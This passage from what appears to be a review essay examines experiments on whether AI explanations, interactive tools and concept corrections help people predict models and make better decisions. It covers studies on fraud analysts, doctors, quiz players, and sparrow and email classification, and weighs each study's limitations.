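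He and colleagues think the explanations gave participants an illusion of understanding. This is plausible because Koehler (1991), cited by Weld and Bansal, found that merely presenting an explanation for a claim makes people consider the claim more likely. However, He and colleagues did not test this cause directly. The AI was wrong about only three of the ten applicants, so each participant had few chances to resist bad advice. The researchers also added the GPT-4 group after registering their original plan.

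A much larger experiment also found no benefit from interaction. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, recruited 1,296 people for each of three tasks. Participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend in one task and whether a defendant would violate the terms of pretrial release in another. In the third, they guessed a person's profession from a short biography. Static explanations coloured the most important features or words. Interactive ones also let participants change the defendant's details or delete words and see how the prediction changed.

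Each participant judged ten cases that resembled the model's training data and ten that did not, such as defendants younger than any in training. Liu and colleagues expected interaction to help people catch the model's mistakes, especially on the unfamiliar cases. Interaction did not significantly improve accuracy or reduce agreement with wrong predictions in any task, on either kind of case. Participants in the interactive conditions took 12 minutes, and the others took 7.

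The features participants said they relied on suggest one reason. In one of the tasks about defendants, people with interactive explanations were more likely to name age and type of offence and less likely to name prior convictions, which was a better predictor. In the other, they more often named race and sex. Race correlated with the outcome in that dataset, so using it was not simply a mistake about the data. But people who explore freely may test the features they already suspect, which could strengthen their biases.

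*The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis* (Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek, 2020) reports the most favourable result, from a small study of 30 data-science practitioners. They judged whether a model had correctly predicted acute kidney injury in 12 hospital patients. Half of the predictions were wrong. For each patient, participants saw one explanation, then a second that showed how the prediction would change with the most important feature, and then two more, including Shapley values. They answered again after each step.

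Between the first and last steps, the share of correct judgements rose from 52.2% to 65.8%, and the share of answers given with certainty rose from 23.1% to 35.3%. The gain in accuracy is larger than any in the other two decision experiments, but it shows the value of several complementary explanations, not of interaction, because everyone saw the same fixed sequence and nobody could ask a question. No group looked at the first explanation three times, so some of the gain may come from thinking longer about each patient. Baniecki and colleagues had also chosen patients for whom three experts largely agreed on what the explanations indicated, which should have made the explanations unusually helpful.

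More explanations did not always help. Accuracy fell after the second step for one patient and after the third for another. Of the 21 participants who commented on drawbacks, 15 mentioned the mental effort of analysing so many explanations.

### Feeling helped

People rate interactive explanations much more highly than their decisions with them warrant. Slack and colleagues had healthcare workers and machine-learning graduate students answer questions about the diabetes model, half with TalkToModel and half with a popular dashboard. Among the healthcare workers, 82% found TalkToModel easier and 73% said they would be more likely to use it. Among the graduate students, 85% found it easier, but only 54% said they would be more likely to use it.

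Slack and colleagues also report that participants were more effective with TalkToModel. But participants were answering questions such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient. These questions tested whether people could find a fact about the model, which a good chat interface should make easier, not whether they could tell when to trust a diagnosis.

Interaction doesn't always make people think better of the model itself. In the admissions experiment, none of the interfaces changed participants' trust in the algorithm. Some said they were still uneasy about a machine making such a decision, or wanted to put their case to a person, and understanding how the formula worked did not resolve these objections.

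Some users are also unsure what to do with interactive tools. Before their main experiment, Liu and colleagues watched 15 students use the tools. Some hardly touched them, while others played with them at length. One student said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." In response, the researchers added a video example and reminders to use the tools.

In the main experiment, people who could edit the defendants' details were more likely to call the AI's help useful than people who saw static explanations, but no form of help significantly improved accuracy in those tasks. In the biography task, seeing the AI's predictions and explanations did improve accuracy, but interaction made no significant difference to how useful people found the help.

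## Whether people can predict a model from its explanations

An explanation can feel helpful without telling people anything reliable about how the model behaves. Simulatability tests check for this by having people predict the model's outputs or errors and comparing their predictions with what the model did. People with a mistaken idea of the model will predict wrongly, even if they rate its explanations highly.

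### How the tests work

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) used two kinds of test. In forward simulation, a person sees a new input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input with the model's output and predicts the output for an altered version of that input. In both tests, an explanation is useful only if people predict better with it than without it.

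That comparison matters because people can score well without knowing anything about the model. Suppose a bird classifier is right 80% of the time. A birdwatcher who recognises every species can predict its answers with 80% accuracy just by naming the birds. Hase and Bansal prevented this by choosing test items so that the model was wrong on half of them, which would lower the birdwatcher's score to 50%.

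Faithfulness doesn't guarantee simulatability either. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* that a model's raw parameters are a perfectly faithful account of it, but people can't use them to predict its outputs.

Asking users what they think of an explanation is a poor substitute for these tests. Hase and Bansal had people rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. They found no evidence that the ratings predicted how accurately people could predict the model, though their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a weak link. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.012 between how plausible people considered a language model's explanation and how well it let them predict the model's other answers. Different people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.388, so noise in the ratings can't account for the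 near-zero correlation.

### Fifty examples with feedback

The 2018 experiment by Chandrasekaran and colleagues used a model that answers questions about images by choosing from 1,000 possible answers. One of its quirks was that, when asked the colour of the grass, it might name the most prominent colour in the picture even if there was no grass.

The researchers recruited 280 workers on Mechanical Turk. Some predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and the others predicted its exact answer. Each worker saw 100 images, all with the same question, such as "Is it raining?" or "What room is this?" The first 50 images were for training and the other 50 were the test. During training, some workers learned after every prediction either whether the model had been right or what it had answered. Nobody got this feedback during the test.

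| Method | Predicting whether the model is right | Predicting its exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same guess every time | 58.29% ("right") | 13.4% ("no") |
| Model's most common answer to each question | – | 31.43% |
| Workers without feedback | 62.66% | 21.27% |
| Workers with feedback | 75.75% | 51.11% |

Feedback raised workers' accuracy by 13.09 percentage points at predicting whether the model would be right, and by 29.84 points at predicting its exact answer. Part of the larger gain came from learning which of the 1,000 answers the model gave most often, which workers without feedback couldn't know. For "What time is it?", for example, it usually gave answers like "daytime" instead of a clock time. Someone who learned only the model's most common answer to their question would have scored 31.43%, which would account for about a third of the gain. Workers with feedback scored almost 20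 points more than that, so they must also have learned which pictures led to which answers. One worker noticed that the model tended to answer "noon" or "morning" when there was food in the picture.

This familiarisation is the "human-in-the-loop" approach that Chandrasekaran and colleagues found to work. The workers received no requests for hints from the model, so the result does not show whether queries or interventions work.

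### Explanations that added nothing

Some workers also saw a bar chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers, an attention map, or a Grad-CAM heat map. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested these explanations with feedback, without feedback, and with feedback only during training. None made a statistically significant difference on either task. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to imagine patterns in the explanations.

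The experiment covered only seven questions and one model from 2016. Its repetitive format also suited familiarisation, because workers saw fifty examples of the same question, such as "What color is the umbrella?", before being tested on fifty more, whereas a real user may ask something different each time. Chandrasekaran and colleagues don't report how many workers saw each explanation, but 280 people spread over so many conditions may have been too few to detect a modest benefit.

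They also trained simple programs to predict whether the model would be right, which gives some idea of how much information each explanation contained.

| Information given to the program | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Highest confidence score | 60% |
| Five highest scores | 61.43% |
| Question and image features | 65% |
| Question features and Grad-CAM map | 73.14% |
| All 1,000 scores | 81% |

The confidence bars contained very little information about whether the model was right. A network given the five highest scores did only about 3 points better than always guessing "right". A network given all 1,000 scores reached 81%, probably because each score's position identified its answer. The bar chart left out the names of the answers because they would have revealed the model's output, so people could hardly have learned much from it.

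The heat maps seem to have contained information that people didn't extract. A network predicted failures better when it received Grad-CAM maps instead of ordinary image features (73.14% against 65%). However, it trained on two-thirds of the dataset's validation questions, while workers saw at most fifty training examples. Workers who had feedback but no heat map scored 75.75%, so they may have learned much of this information from the pictures. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give the machine results only for context and draw no conclusions about how people and machines compare.

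### What people read into a heat map

Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021), in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, suggest why attention maps don't help people predict whether a model will be right. They tested this with a newer model that answers questions about images, and people's predictions were 57.18% accurate without attention maps and 56.87% accurate with them. People expected a correct answer more often when the map highlighted the part of the image that mattered to the question, but the maps were about equally relevant whether the model was right or wrong. The maps' average correlation with maps of where humans looked was 0.32 for correct answers and 0.31 for incorrect ones. For example, a map may highlight the truck even when the model mistakes a dump truck for a pickup.

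Ray and colleagues then trained a second network to predict the model's failures and used Grad-CAM to highlight the regions behind those predictions. Showing people these "error maps" along with attention maps improved their predictions by about 30%. People can therefore use a heat map if it highlights something that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. But an error map explains the second network's prediction, and showing people that prediction alone might have helped just as much.

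*A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020) conflicts more directly with the 2018 result. Its 90 participants made 10,513 predictions of whether a model would be right. Groups that saw explanations did better than a control group, though the difference was significant only for cases where the model was wrong. After each prediction, all participants, including the control group, saw the correct answer and the model's top five answers. The explanations therefore helped people predict the model beyond what familiarisation did, unlike those in the 2018 study.

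The difference may come from the questions. Alipour and colleagues used 3,969 image-question pairs and left out yes-or-no and counting questions, so participants couldn't rely on learning the model's habits with a single question. Some of the explanations also included people's descriptions of the objects in the picture, which told participants more about the scene than the model's internals could. The statistics may also overstate the certainty of the result, because the significance test apparently used individual predictions, many of which came from the same person.

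One group could interact with the explanation by redrawing the attention map and having the model answer again. This group was more confident in its predictions than the other groups but less accurate on average. Across the study, when the model was wrong, people who rated an explanation more helpful tended to predict less accurately.

### Five methods under tighter controls

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from a table of personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the model's output for the same cases again.

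The new cases had no explanations, because an explanation such as LIME's can give away the output. Hase and Bansal criticise the 2018 experiment for explaining the same items that people had to predict. But this flaw would tend to make explanations look more useful than they are, so it can't be why the experiment found no benefit. It is a bigger concern for positive results. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes a study in which people predicted outputs from the explanations alone and found some kinds useful, but this may only mean that those explanations gave away the output.

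Besides LIME, the students saw three other methods. Anchor gives a rule under which the output almost always stays the same. A prototype model classifies a case by its similarity to stored examples and shows the closest one. A "decision boundary" method edits the input step by step until the output changes. Some students saw a combination of all four methods. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. Each dataset column combines both kinds of test, and each test column combines both datasets.

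| Explanation | Film reviews | Income | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 | +11.25 | +5.70 | +5.25 |
| Anchor | +1.71 | +5.01 | +0.86 | +5.66 |
| Prototype | +3.68 | +1.68 | −2.64 | +9.53 |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 | +5.27 | −0.92 | +2.48 |
| All four | +3.80 | +0.33 | −2.07 | +7.36 |

Only LIME's change on the income data and the prototype model's change on the counterfactual test were statistically significant. With twenty comparisons, one such result would be expected by chance. The margins of error were mostly 8 to 11 points either way, so the study doesn't rule out useful gains from the other methods. Its results mostly agree with the 2018 experiment, but explanations may still help with simple tables, where a few named features may account for most of the output.

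In one example where the explanations fell short, the model had classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Students had to predict its output for a version that replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and made other changes. Anchor's rule was that reviews like this are positive if they contain "bittersweet", which doesn't cover reviews without the word. After students had seen the explanations, only 7 of 13 responses gave the correct prediction, "negative".

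### How accurate a heat map has to be

In these studies, an explanation could fail because it misdescribed the model or because people couldn't use it. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, separated the two causes by simulating the AI, so they knew exactly what determined its decisions. Each input was a wavy line with a peak or a valley added at a random place, and the AI classified the line only by which of the two had been added. The rest of the line had peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed the explanation, a heat map, to know where to look.

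The researchers divided 200 people into four groups, whose heat maps overlapped the true location by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants made 20 predictions with feedback and 20 without.

| Overlap with the true location | Average accuracy in the test | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

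Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was clearly lower when the heat maps had 70% or 55% overlap than when they had 100%, but the difference between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect heat maps for a one-feature rule and feedback after each of 20 examples, some people predicted very well while others stayed near chance. Participants' ratings of the explanations tracked their accuracy only when the heat maps were fully correct, and a real user usually can't tell whether they are.

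The results still disagree with the 2018 finding, because better heat maps made the AI more predictable. This is probably because people in the 2018 study could see the umbrella or the rain for themselves, and feedback was enough to teach them the model's habits. In Baer and colleagues' task, feedback did little for people with inaccurate heat maps because they didn't know which part of the line mattered. Heat maps may therefore help most with data that people can't interpret by eye, if the maps are accurate.

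### Predicting a language model's other answers

A language model's written reasons can state a general rule, which a heat map can't do. Chen and colleagues tested whether people could apply such rules to related questions. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. They defined the precision of an explanation as

precision = matching predictions / questions for which the explanation implies an answer

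They also measured its generality, which is higher when those questions are more varied. For factual yes-or-no questions, people read each explanation and judged what answer, if any, it implied.

Precision was 81–84% for GPT-4 and about 77% for GPT-3.5. In one failure, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork. But when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, it answered no. Reasoning written before the answer was no more precise overall than an explanation written afterwards.

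These figures don't show how much the explanations helped, because nobody made predictions without them. They also exclude the roughly 40% of questions for which the explanation implied no answer. Hong and Roth addressed both problems in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* They had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to altered questions, first without its explanation and then with it, and required a guess every time.

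Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but the gain in accuracy is too small to be good evidence against the 2018 finding. It is a concern that the explanations made people much more confident when their predictions had barely improved.

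People's comments suggest that the explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the altered question, but not when the alteration changed a condition the explanation hadn't mentioned. Sometimes a persuasive detail led people away from a correct guess. One person read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and inferred that the model would judge police work dangerous.

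Explanations may help more when people judge an answer they can see. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged whether a language model's answer was correct. Those who couldn't solve the problem themselves did much better when they saw the model's reasoning, a summary of it, or arguments for and against the answer than when they saw only the solution. In the 2018 study, workers had to predict failures before they saw the model's answer, and the explanations gave them no argument to check. But people who can spot a flawed argument may still be unable to predict how the model will behave next time.

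Most real requests to language models also have no single answer to predict. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an explanation can still be useful if it narrows down the possibilities. For example, if a model's explanation is that a news summary should include the key event, a reader could predict that the model's summary of an article about the opening of the Paris Olympics will mention the ceremony, though not in what words.

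### Language models in place of people

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so many researchers now have language models make the predictions. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses such predictions, made with and without explanations, to compare the reasons a model gives with lists of important features put into words.

The most favourable results come from such tests. In the study by Mayne, Kang and colleagues, models' explanations of their own answers raised the accuracy of other models' predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The explanations delivered from 6.0% of the possible improvement on moral dilemmas about a self-driving car to 42.8% on diabetes. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue into four men, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures when the numbers were equal. But when the researchers swapped the sexes of the two groups,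 it chose to swerve into the men.

Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because a model may give different answers to the same question. Mayne, Kang and colleagues estimated that even always predicting Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would achieve only 77.8% of the possible improvement. Its explanations gave 35.6%, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall.

A language model may also predict well without using the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had language models predict how classifiers would label texts. Half of the classifiers' labels in the test sets were wrong, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 50%. Yet on several datasets the predictors scored above 70% when they knew only the task and the category names, so they must have made many of the same mistakes as the classifiers. Adding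 explanations usually made little difference. For one set of biographies, the predictors scored the same whether the explanation associated dentists with "teeth" or wrongly treated academic terms as evidence against the label.

Replacing the category names with labels such as "Class_1" didn't solve the problem, because the best "explanation" was then one that named the category. This revealed what "Class_1" stood for but gave no information about how the classifier worked.

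This criticism applies most to absolute scores. Mayne, Kang and colleagues measured the improvement over predictions made without explanations, so the baseline already included anything the predictors could work out on their own. Their result is therefore good evidence that the explanations contain information about the models, but it doesn't show that people can use that information.

Hong and Roth's comparison suggests that people may get much less from explanations than language models do. Explanations from several models raised a weaker language model's prediction accuracy by an average of about 30 points and a stronger one's by about 15, while human participants gained 2 points. Some of the difference probably arose because the language models could decline to guess, which counted against them, and they declined less often when given an explanation. But on the questions that people also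 answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, and random yes-or-no guesses would match half the time.

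## Whether people make better decisions when they can correct the model

Being able to predict a model's outputs does not guarantee better decisions with it. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which people's success at predicting a model from its explanations did not indicate how well those explanations helped them with a real task. Researchers therefore have to test decisions directly. They can find out whether explanations help only by comparing decisions made with and without them, using the same model's output. To find out whether corrections help, they have to compare people who can correct the model with people who see the same information but can't change it.

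### Fraud analysts with and without explanations

Online shops often approve safe-looking card payments automatically, reject the riskiest, and send the uncertain ones to human analysts. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) tested post-hoc explanations on three professional analysts, using real payments from the uncertain group. The analysts first saw only the payment details, then the details with a model's fraud score, and finally the details with both the score and an explanation. The explanation listed the six features that contributed most to the score, according to LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees.

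The analysts were right 62% of the time with the payment details alone, 51% with the model's score added, and 57–60% with the score and an explanation. They took about 60 seconds per payment without the model and 43–50 seconds with it. The explanations seemed to recover some of the accuracy lost by adding the score, but their advantage over the score alone was not statistically significant. Half of the payments were fraudulent, far more than the analysts would normally see, which may have distorted their judgement.

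Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts under more realistic conditions. Only 15% of the payments were fraudulent, as in the shop's own data, and the analysts could pass a doubtful payment to a senior colleague. The researchers also measured mistakes by what they cost the shop. Blocking a legitimate $100 purchase had an expected cost of $80, made up of a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing a customer whose future purchases were worth $300. Approving a fraudulent $100 purchase cost $300, partly because lax checks attract more fraud. The final measure is

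regret = revenue lost through wrong decisions / revenue from perfect decisions

Two conditions used fake explanations. One listed features at random, and the other listed irrelevant ones such as the last two digits of the buyer's internet address.

| Information shown | Regret | Seconds per payment | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | 9.5% | 79 | 76.6% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51 | 82.2% |
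| With SHAP | 9.7% | 67 | 81.9% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 | 80.9% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 58 | 83.2% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56 | 82.7% |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 | 81.2% |

The times include a ten-minute penalty for each payment passed to a senior analyst. The score made the analysts much faster. Adding real explanations slowed them down without significantly changing regret or accuracy. Fake explanations made of random features did about as well, although the analysts rated the information as much worse. LIME and TreeInterpreter made the analysts more confident than the score alone did, but did not improve their decisions.

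Accuracy would have been a poor measure here, because someone who approved every payment would have been 85% accurate, better than the analysts in any condition, while letting through all the fraud.

The study had only three analysts, so it can't show how explanations affect people with less experience. The analysts always worked without the score first, so practice may account for part of the score's apparent benefit. They saw the fake explanations last, and by then they may have learned to ignore explanations altogether.

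### Quiz players and their computer teammate

*What can AI do for me?* (Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2019) reports a more favourable result from Quizbowl, a trivia game in which the clues get easier as the question goes on. Players can interrupt at any word to answer, gaining ten points for a right answer and losing five for a wrong one. A program helped them by searching Wikipedia and old quiz questions for the closest match to the words revealed so far. Players saw its ten best guesses, the words in the question that had produced the match, the matching passages, some combination of these, or nothing.

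Thirty experts answered 1,983 questions, and thirty novices answered 600. All three kinds of help were meant to explain the program's answer. The highlighted words helped experts most, and the passages helped novices most. One question described an essay whose author had refused to pay a poll tax. Three experts who saw a passage about Thoreau answered correctly before the question was half over. Without the passage, the earliest correct answer came 72% of the way through.

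With help, novices interrupted about as early as experts but were less accurate. Feng and Boyd-Graber conclude that novices trusted the program too much and couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones.

The estimated benefits compare each kind of help with no help. A passage about Thoreau reveals the program's answer as well as supporting it, so players may have benefited from the answer rather than the explanation. Amarasinghe and colleagues make the same criticism of a study in which five anaesthetists judged the risk of low blood oxygen. The anaesthetists did better with a model and its SHAP explanations than with no help, but nobody tested them with only the model's output.

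### What a hundred experiments have in common

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed every result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average performances divided by their standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the people or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). Explanations made no significant difference.

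The relative ability of the person and the AI mattered much more. When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI alone did better, adding a person made the results worse (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe a pair of tasks that show this difference. People classified 81% of bird images correctly, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the same kind of AI system 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to overrule the AI. AI systems have improved greatly since 2023, so they probably outperform people alone on more of these tasks now.

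More than 95% of the systems gave the person the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, too few to show whether that works better.

A more recent analysis suggests that explanations may help when people also get feedback. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same studies and recorded whether participants were told the correct answer after each case. When participants had both explanations and this feedback, humans and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone (g = 0.30), but with explanations and no feedback they did worse (g = −0.31).

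The favourable figure rests on 24 of the 370 results, and its margin of error includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so those that gave feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. It is still plausible that feedback helps, because people who never find out which answers were wrong have little chance of learning which explanations to distrust. Feedback also helped people learn how a model behaves in the experiment by Chandrasekaran and colleagues.

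### Doctors and card players with sliders

In simulations, correcting a concept bottleneck model's concepts can make it far more accurate. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues tested whether this also happens when people decide what to correct (*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, 2025).

In the first study, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs as malignant melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a benign growth. The model classified 70% of these photographs correctly. It displayed its values for clinical concepts such as "plaque" and "scale", and participants could change each value with a slider. Half of the participants also saw heat maps.

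Seven of the 12 doctors used the sliders. They made 93 changes, of which only 14 altered the model's diagnosis. These seven doctors were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the other five. The sample is too small to rule out a useful effect. Every doctor had the model, its concepts and the sliders, so the study can't show whether any of these helped doctors make better decisions than they would have made alone.

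Furby and colleagues also found that doctors agreed with the model on 82% of the photographs where they changed nothing, well above the model's accuracy. Where they made changes, they agreed with its original diagnosis only 66% of the time. Furby and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the sliders helped doctors trust the model about as much as it deserved. But doctors probably used the sliders when they already doubted the diagnosis, which would produce the same pattern.

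In the second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. The model's concepts described the cards, such as the total in the player's hand. One version of the model suggested the right move about 99% of the time and the other about 81%, according to a standard strategy guide. Some groups saw only the suggestion, some also saw the concepts, and some could change them. The table leaves out the groups that saw heat maps.

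| Help available | Accuracy with the better model | Accuracy with the worse model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Suggestion and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Sliders available but not used | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Sliders used | 83.8% | 84.3% |

Showing the concepts improved accuracy significantly compared with showing only the suggestion. Using the sliders did not improve it significantly, but judging by the results for the worse model, they may help when there are more mistakes to correct. Each group had only about 13 people, and the players chose whether to use the sliders. Anyone who had always followed the better model would have done better than every group in the table.

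Of the 52 players who had sliders, with or without heat maps, 23 used the sliders, on about 60 moves. On those moves, they agreed with the model's original suggestion 77% of the time and with its final suggestion 83%. Furby and colleagues treat agreement as a sign of trust and warn that the sliders can lead to too much trust. But players could also have changed the concepts until the model suggested the move they already wanted, which would raise agreement without necessarily changing their trust.

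### Four levels of support

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran a much larger test with better comparisons. Their 705 participants either classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, or identified sparrows as Le Conte's or Savannah. Each person judged ten items without feedback. The model classified eight of the ten correctly.

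The researchers assigned participants to one of four levels of support. One group worked alone, and another saw only the model's label. The other two groups also saw whether the model had detected each of six concepts, such as "time pressure" in an email or "striped chest" on a bird. One of these groups could click on a concept to change it and see whether the label changed.

| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
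|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

For emails, all three kinds of support were significantly better than none, but they did not differ significantly from each other. For sparrows, only the two groups with concepts did significantly better than people working alone, and neither was significantly better than the group with the label. Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of correcting the model, and they differ by at most one point.

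The instructions may explain some of the benefit of concepts. Everyone in the sparrow study saw three example photographs of each species, but only the two groups with concepts also received a description of the six features and which species each one indicated. Their advantage over people working alone could have come partly from knowing which features to look for, rather than from the model's detection of them.

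Seeing concepts helped people resist some of the model's mistakes. When the model misclassified an email, people who saw only the label were right 55% of the time, compared with 68% for people who also saw concepts they couldn't edit. The sparrow results don't show the same benefit, since the significant gains over working alone came from birds the model had identified correctly.

Accepting every label from the model would have given a score of 80%. The groups with concepts did slightly better than both unaided people and the model, which they beat by only two or three points. Vaccaro and colleagues rarely found this kind of joint gain.

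### The people who never made a correction

About a third of the participants who could edit concepts never did so (31 of 87 with emails and 30 of 86 with sparrows), although they were instructed to adjust any concept they disagreed with, even if they accepted the label.

When Bogani and colleagues excluded these people, accuracy on sparrows in the editable group rose to 86%. This was significantly better than the 79% for the label alone, but only just (p = 0.049), and still not significantly better than the 82% for concepts that people couldn't edit. Excluding the same kind of participant didn't significantly change the comparisons for emails.

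This raises a self-selection problem. People who bother to correct a model may be more careful in general, and might have done better with any kind of support. The other groups also included careless people, but nobody could identify and remove them in the same way.

Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that self-selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same exclusion did not produce a comparable improvement for emails. The contrast looks less sharp in their supplementary results, where accuracy improved in both studies, though by less for emails. After the exclusion, the editable group's odds of a correct answer rose from 1.65 to 2.04 times those of people working alone for emails, and from 1.98 to 2.69 times for sparrows. Carefulness may also matter more when the task is to examine an unfamiliar bird.

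Comparing answers from the same people is more convincing. Among participants who made at least one correction in the sparrow study, the odds of a right answer were almost three times as high for birds where they changed a concept as for birds where they changed nothing. The analysis allowed for differences between participants and between photographs, so a general tendency to be careful can't easily explain this. But people may have made corrections when they could see a feature clearly, which would have made them more likely to identify the bird anyway. An experiment that required a random half of the participants to check every concept would help separate these explanations.

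Bogani and colleagues also excluded many participants for inattention, far more from some groups than others. In the sparrow study, 130 people working alone failed an attention check, compared with nine who had editable concepts. The people left in the unaided group may therefore have been unusually attentive, which would make support look less helpful than it is. The results did not change when the researchers analyzed only the first 400 participants, recruited before they began adding people to the depleted groups.

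### Choosing where a classifier looks

A person can also correct a model by telling it which part of an image to use. Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always*, using a bird classifier that divides a photograph into 49 patches and compares them with patches from similar training photographs. In one example, the classifier used only patches from a cardinal's body and identified the bird as a summer tanager. When the user added the beak, the classifier identified the bird correctly.

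Eighteen machine-learning experts made 1,400 decisions about whether to accept the classifier's original answer, which was wrong half the time. With a fixed explanation, which displayed matching patches from five training photographs, they were right 72.68% of the time. When they could also choose the patches and see the new answer, they were right 73.57% of the time. The difference was not significant, but accuracy varied by more than ten percentage points between participants, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Furby and colleagues cite the two accuracy figures the other way round.

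Choosing patches did not help people catch the classifier's mistakes. They correctly rejected 60.1% of wrong answers with the fixed explanation and 59.4% with the interactive one. How well they did depended on what happened when they chose new patches:

| Original answer | Answer after choosing patches | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Unchanged | 90.8% |
| Right | Changed to a wrong one | 75.2% |
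| Wrong | Unchanged | 52.6% |
| Wrong | Changed to another wrong one | 62.1% |
| Wrong | Changed to the right one | 65.4% |

People seem to have treated an unchanged answer as confirmation. This helped when the answer was right but made them less likely to reject a wrong one. Even when the patches they chose led the classifier to identify the right species, they accepted the original wrong answer about a third of the time.

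Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues point out that most of the birds were already clear and central in the photographs, so there was little to gain from directing the classifier's attention. More cluttered scenes might give a better result. The experiment also counted only decisions about the original answer, so it can't show how often people's guidance made the classifier itself more accurate.

### Why the gains shrink with real people

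Real people make far fewer corrections than a simulation, which corrects as many concepts as the researcher specifies. Participants in the sparrow study changed a concept 33% of the time when the model had it wrong, and only 22% of the time with emails. The doctors and card players who had sliders often did not use them.

People also changed concepts that were right, 5% of the time with sparrows and 9% with emails. Most of the model's concepts are right, so there are more chances to make this mistake than to correct a wrong concept. If the model gets one of the six concepts wrong, the average participant would make 0.33 right changes and 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 wrong ones per sparrow. Per email, they would make 0.22 right changes and 0.45 wrong ones. Some of the wrong changes were probably experiments to see what the model would do. Others may reflect real disagreement, since two of the researchers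 initially agreed on only 74% of the concept labels for emails, compared with 90% for sparrows.

Even a correct change may not affect the output. A doctor may consider a feature decisive, but if the model gives it a weight close to zero, correcting its value won't change the diagnosis. Furby and colleagues found signs of this mismatch. People's corrections usually made the concept values more accurate, but the model's diagnoses and suggested moves mostly did not improve, except with the worse blackjack model. In the blackjack study, only 29 of the 243 changes altered the suggested move.

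The interface can also limit users' corrections. A simulation replaces every concept value with the true one, including those the model had right but was unsure about. In Bogani and colleagues' experiments, concept values ran from −1 to 1, and a click could only reverse the model's answer. If the model gave "striped chest" a value of 0.2, a user who agreed could not raise it to 1. Clicking once set it to −1, and clicking again restored the 0.2. A user could therefore correct every visible mistake and still leave the model with much weaker evidence than a simulation would give it. The sliders in Furby and colleagues' study allowed intermediate values, but Bogani and colleagues object that these are hard to interpret for a concept that is either present or absent.

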